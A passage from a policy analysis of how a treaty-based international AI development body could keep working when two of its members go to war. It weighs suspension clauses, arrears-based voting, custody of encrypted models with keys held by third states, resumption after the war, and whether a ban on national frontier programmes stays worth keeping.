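| Second seat | Meetings, records and perhaps computing | A second computing site may cost as much as the first |
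| Automatic resumption | The members' bargain after the war | The victim may have to share with its recent attacker |

The mine convention shows why a continuity clause should not cover the whole treaty. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2025) points out that the convention's drafters took the words "under any circumstances" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they had an established meaning. The wording gave the states that objected to Ukraine's suspension a strong legal case, but it did not make Ukraine comply. Robert Kolb writes in Articles of War that strict rules on leaving in wartime may discourage states from joining such treaties. A state with a hostile neighbour would have similar doubts about an AI treaty that obliged it to share models with an invader. The clause is safer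 if it covers only the organs, property, immunities and dues.

The right to suspend can then be specific to each obligation. Sharing with an enemy should stop on the day of the notice, since every day of delay helps the attacker. A delay makes more sense for the ban, because the other members need time to respond. The four months' notice that Finke recommends for withdrawal would be fairly short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements. The clause could also require the members at peace to approve before a belligerent may suspend the ban. They would then make the judgment that A can veto in the Security Council. However, C and D, whose 27 votes could decide the matter, might vote according to their alliances.

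The body can adopt a wartime voting rule that doesn't require it to blame either member. One model is article 19 of the UN Charter, under which a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears reach two years of contributions. With a lower threshold, such as six months of contributions, A would lose its votes if it stopped paying, while B could keep its votes by continuing to pay. This protects a victim that can still afford its share. A victim whose treasury is collapsing would need an exemption, and A would complain that the exemption was written to help B.

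Custody has some precedents. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state that closes its embassy may leave the building, property and archives in the care of a third state acceptable to the host. During the Second World War, Switzerland looked after Germany's consulate in San Francisco in this way until the American government took over the premises. A custodian on a belligerent's territory can evidently stay only as long as the belligerent allows, so the AI models should be kept somewhere else. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)* suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank as a template for an organization that controls a powerful technology. The fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the agency owns and stores in Kazakhstan. But uranium is easy to count and nobody can duplicate it, whereas a member that has held a complete model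 may have kept a copy.

The body could therefore encrypt its models and divide the keys among C, D and E, so that any two of them would be needed to unlock the models. Neither A nor B could then run a newly trained model alone. This also improves on the arrangement that Finke mentions, in which states hold keys to one another's computing infrastructure and can stop AI development by withholding them. If those states went to war, each could withhold its keys to damage the other. If third states held the keys, A would have to pressure two governments at once. Work would be slower in peacetime, because routine use of the models would depend on three bureaucracies.

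The cheapest second seat is an office in C with copies of the accounts, the staff records and the encrypted models. This would have been enough when A attacked B, and would let the council keep working if A attacked H. It would not replace the computing site, so members that want training to continue have to pay for spare machines before a war, since even a fast replacement takes months to build.

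Automatic resumption is hard to apply when a war ends without a clear date, as wars often do. The fighting in Korea stopped with an armistice in 1953, and no peace treaty followed. A useful clause would name an event that triggers resumption, such as a vote of the members at peace, and restore the duties in stages. Contributions and staff exchanges could resume first. Sharing with A should wait until inspectors have confirmed that A has closed its national programme and handed over or destroyed what it built, because otherwise A would have everyone else's models as well as its own.

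Limited suspension and a voting rule would probably serve most founders best, because they impose little burden in peacetime and deal with the problems that arise first. Custody comes next, but it is worth the daily inconvenience only if the members take the risk of war among themselves seriously, and governments setting up a joint project may be reluctant to admit that risk.

### If nobody complies

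A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it doesn't matter. A has invaded a fellow member, so a presumption in an annex will not deter it, and B will build whatever it needs to survive. If neither obeys the treaty, its legal continuity has no practical effect.

The written agreements still settle many practical questions. The body owns the chips in H because it is a legal person under a treaty that remains in force. If the treaty had ended, A could claim 30 per cent of the machines as a former shareholder, and H's creditors might try to seize the rest. The body can also bring a claim against A for any of its employees A has killed or equipment A has destroyed. As a member, A accepted the body's legal personality and cannot easily deny it now.

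Similarly, A would owe its pre-invasion debts even if the treaty had ended, but because the treaty continues, new contributions keep falling due. After three years of war in which A paid nothing, its arrears would equal 90 per cent of one year's full budget, a substantial sum to settle in a peace agreement. A valid suspension of the duty to pay would prevent that debt from building up, which is why the formal notice and the objections to it are worth making.

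Immunities protect an employee in H as long as H respects them, even if A does not. C, D and E are still entitled to the models and still owe one another their contributions, however A behaves. Resuming a suspended treaty is also much easier than negotiating a new one, which six parliaments might have to approve while one of the countries was still recovering from the war. Ukraine preferred suspension to withdrawal for much the same reason.

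All these benefits depend on somebody who still obeys the law, such as a bank, a court in C or the government of H. The reply to the sceptic fails where the outcome depends only on the party breaking the rules. If A's army occupies the computing site, the body's title to the chips only gives it a claim to pursue later. The right to resume may also be of little use after a long war. A body that has run on 45 per cent of its budget for three years will have fallen behind, and its members would regain access to obsolete models.

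The reply is weakest for the ban. Payments from four of the six members are still useful, but a ban that only four obey may achieve almost nothing. Scher and colleagues say of their own proposal that if only the cautious stop, the others will carry on towards superintelligence. They estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months. In the invented case, C, D, E and H would be obeying the ban while two richer states raced each other, and the ban would keep the four from building defences without making them much safer. Keeping it in force would then leave them worse off, because it would bind only the members that keep their word. For this clause alone, the founders would do better to release every member after a fixed notice period once any member has started its own frontier programme.
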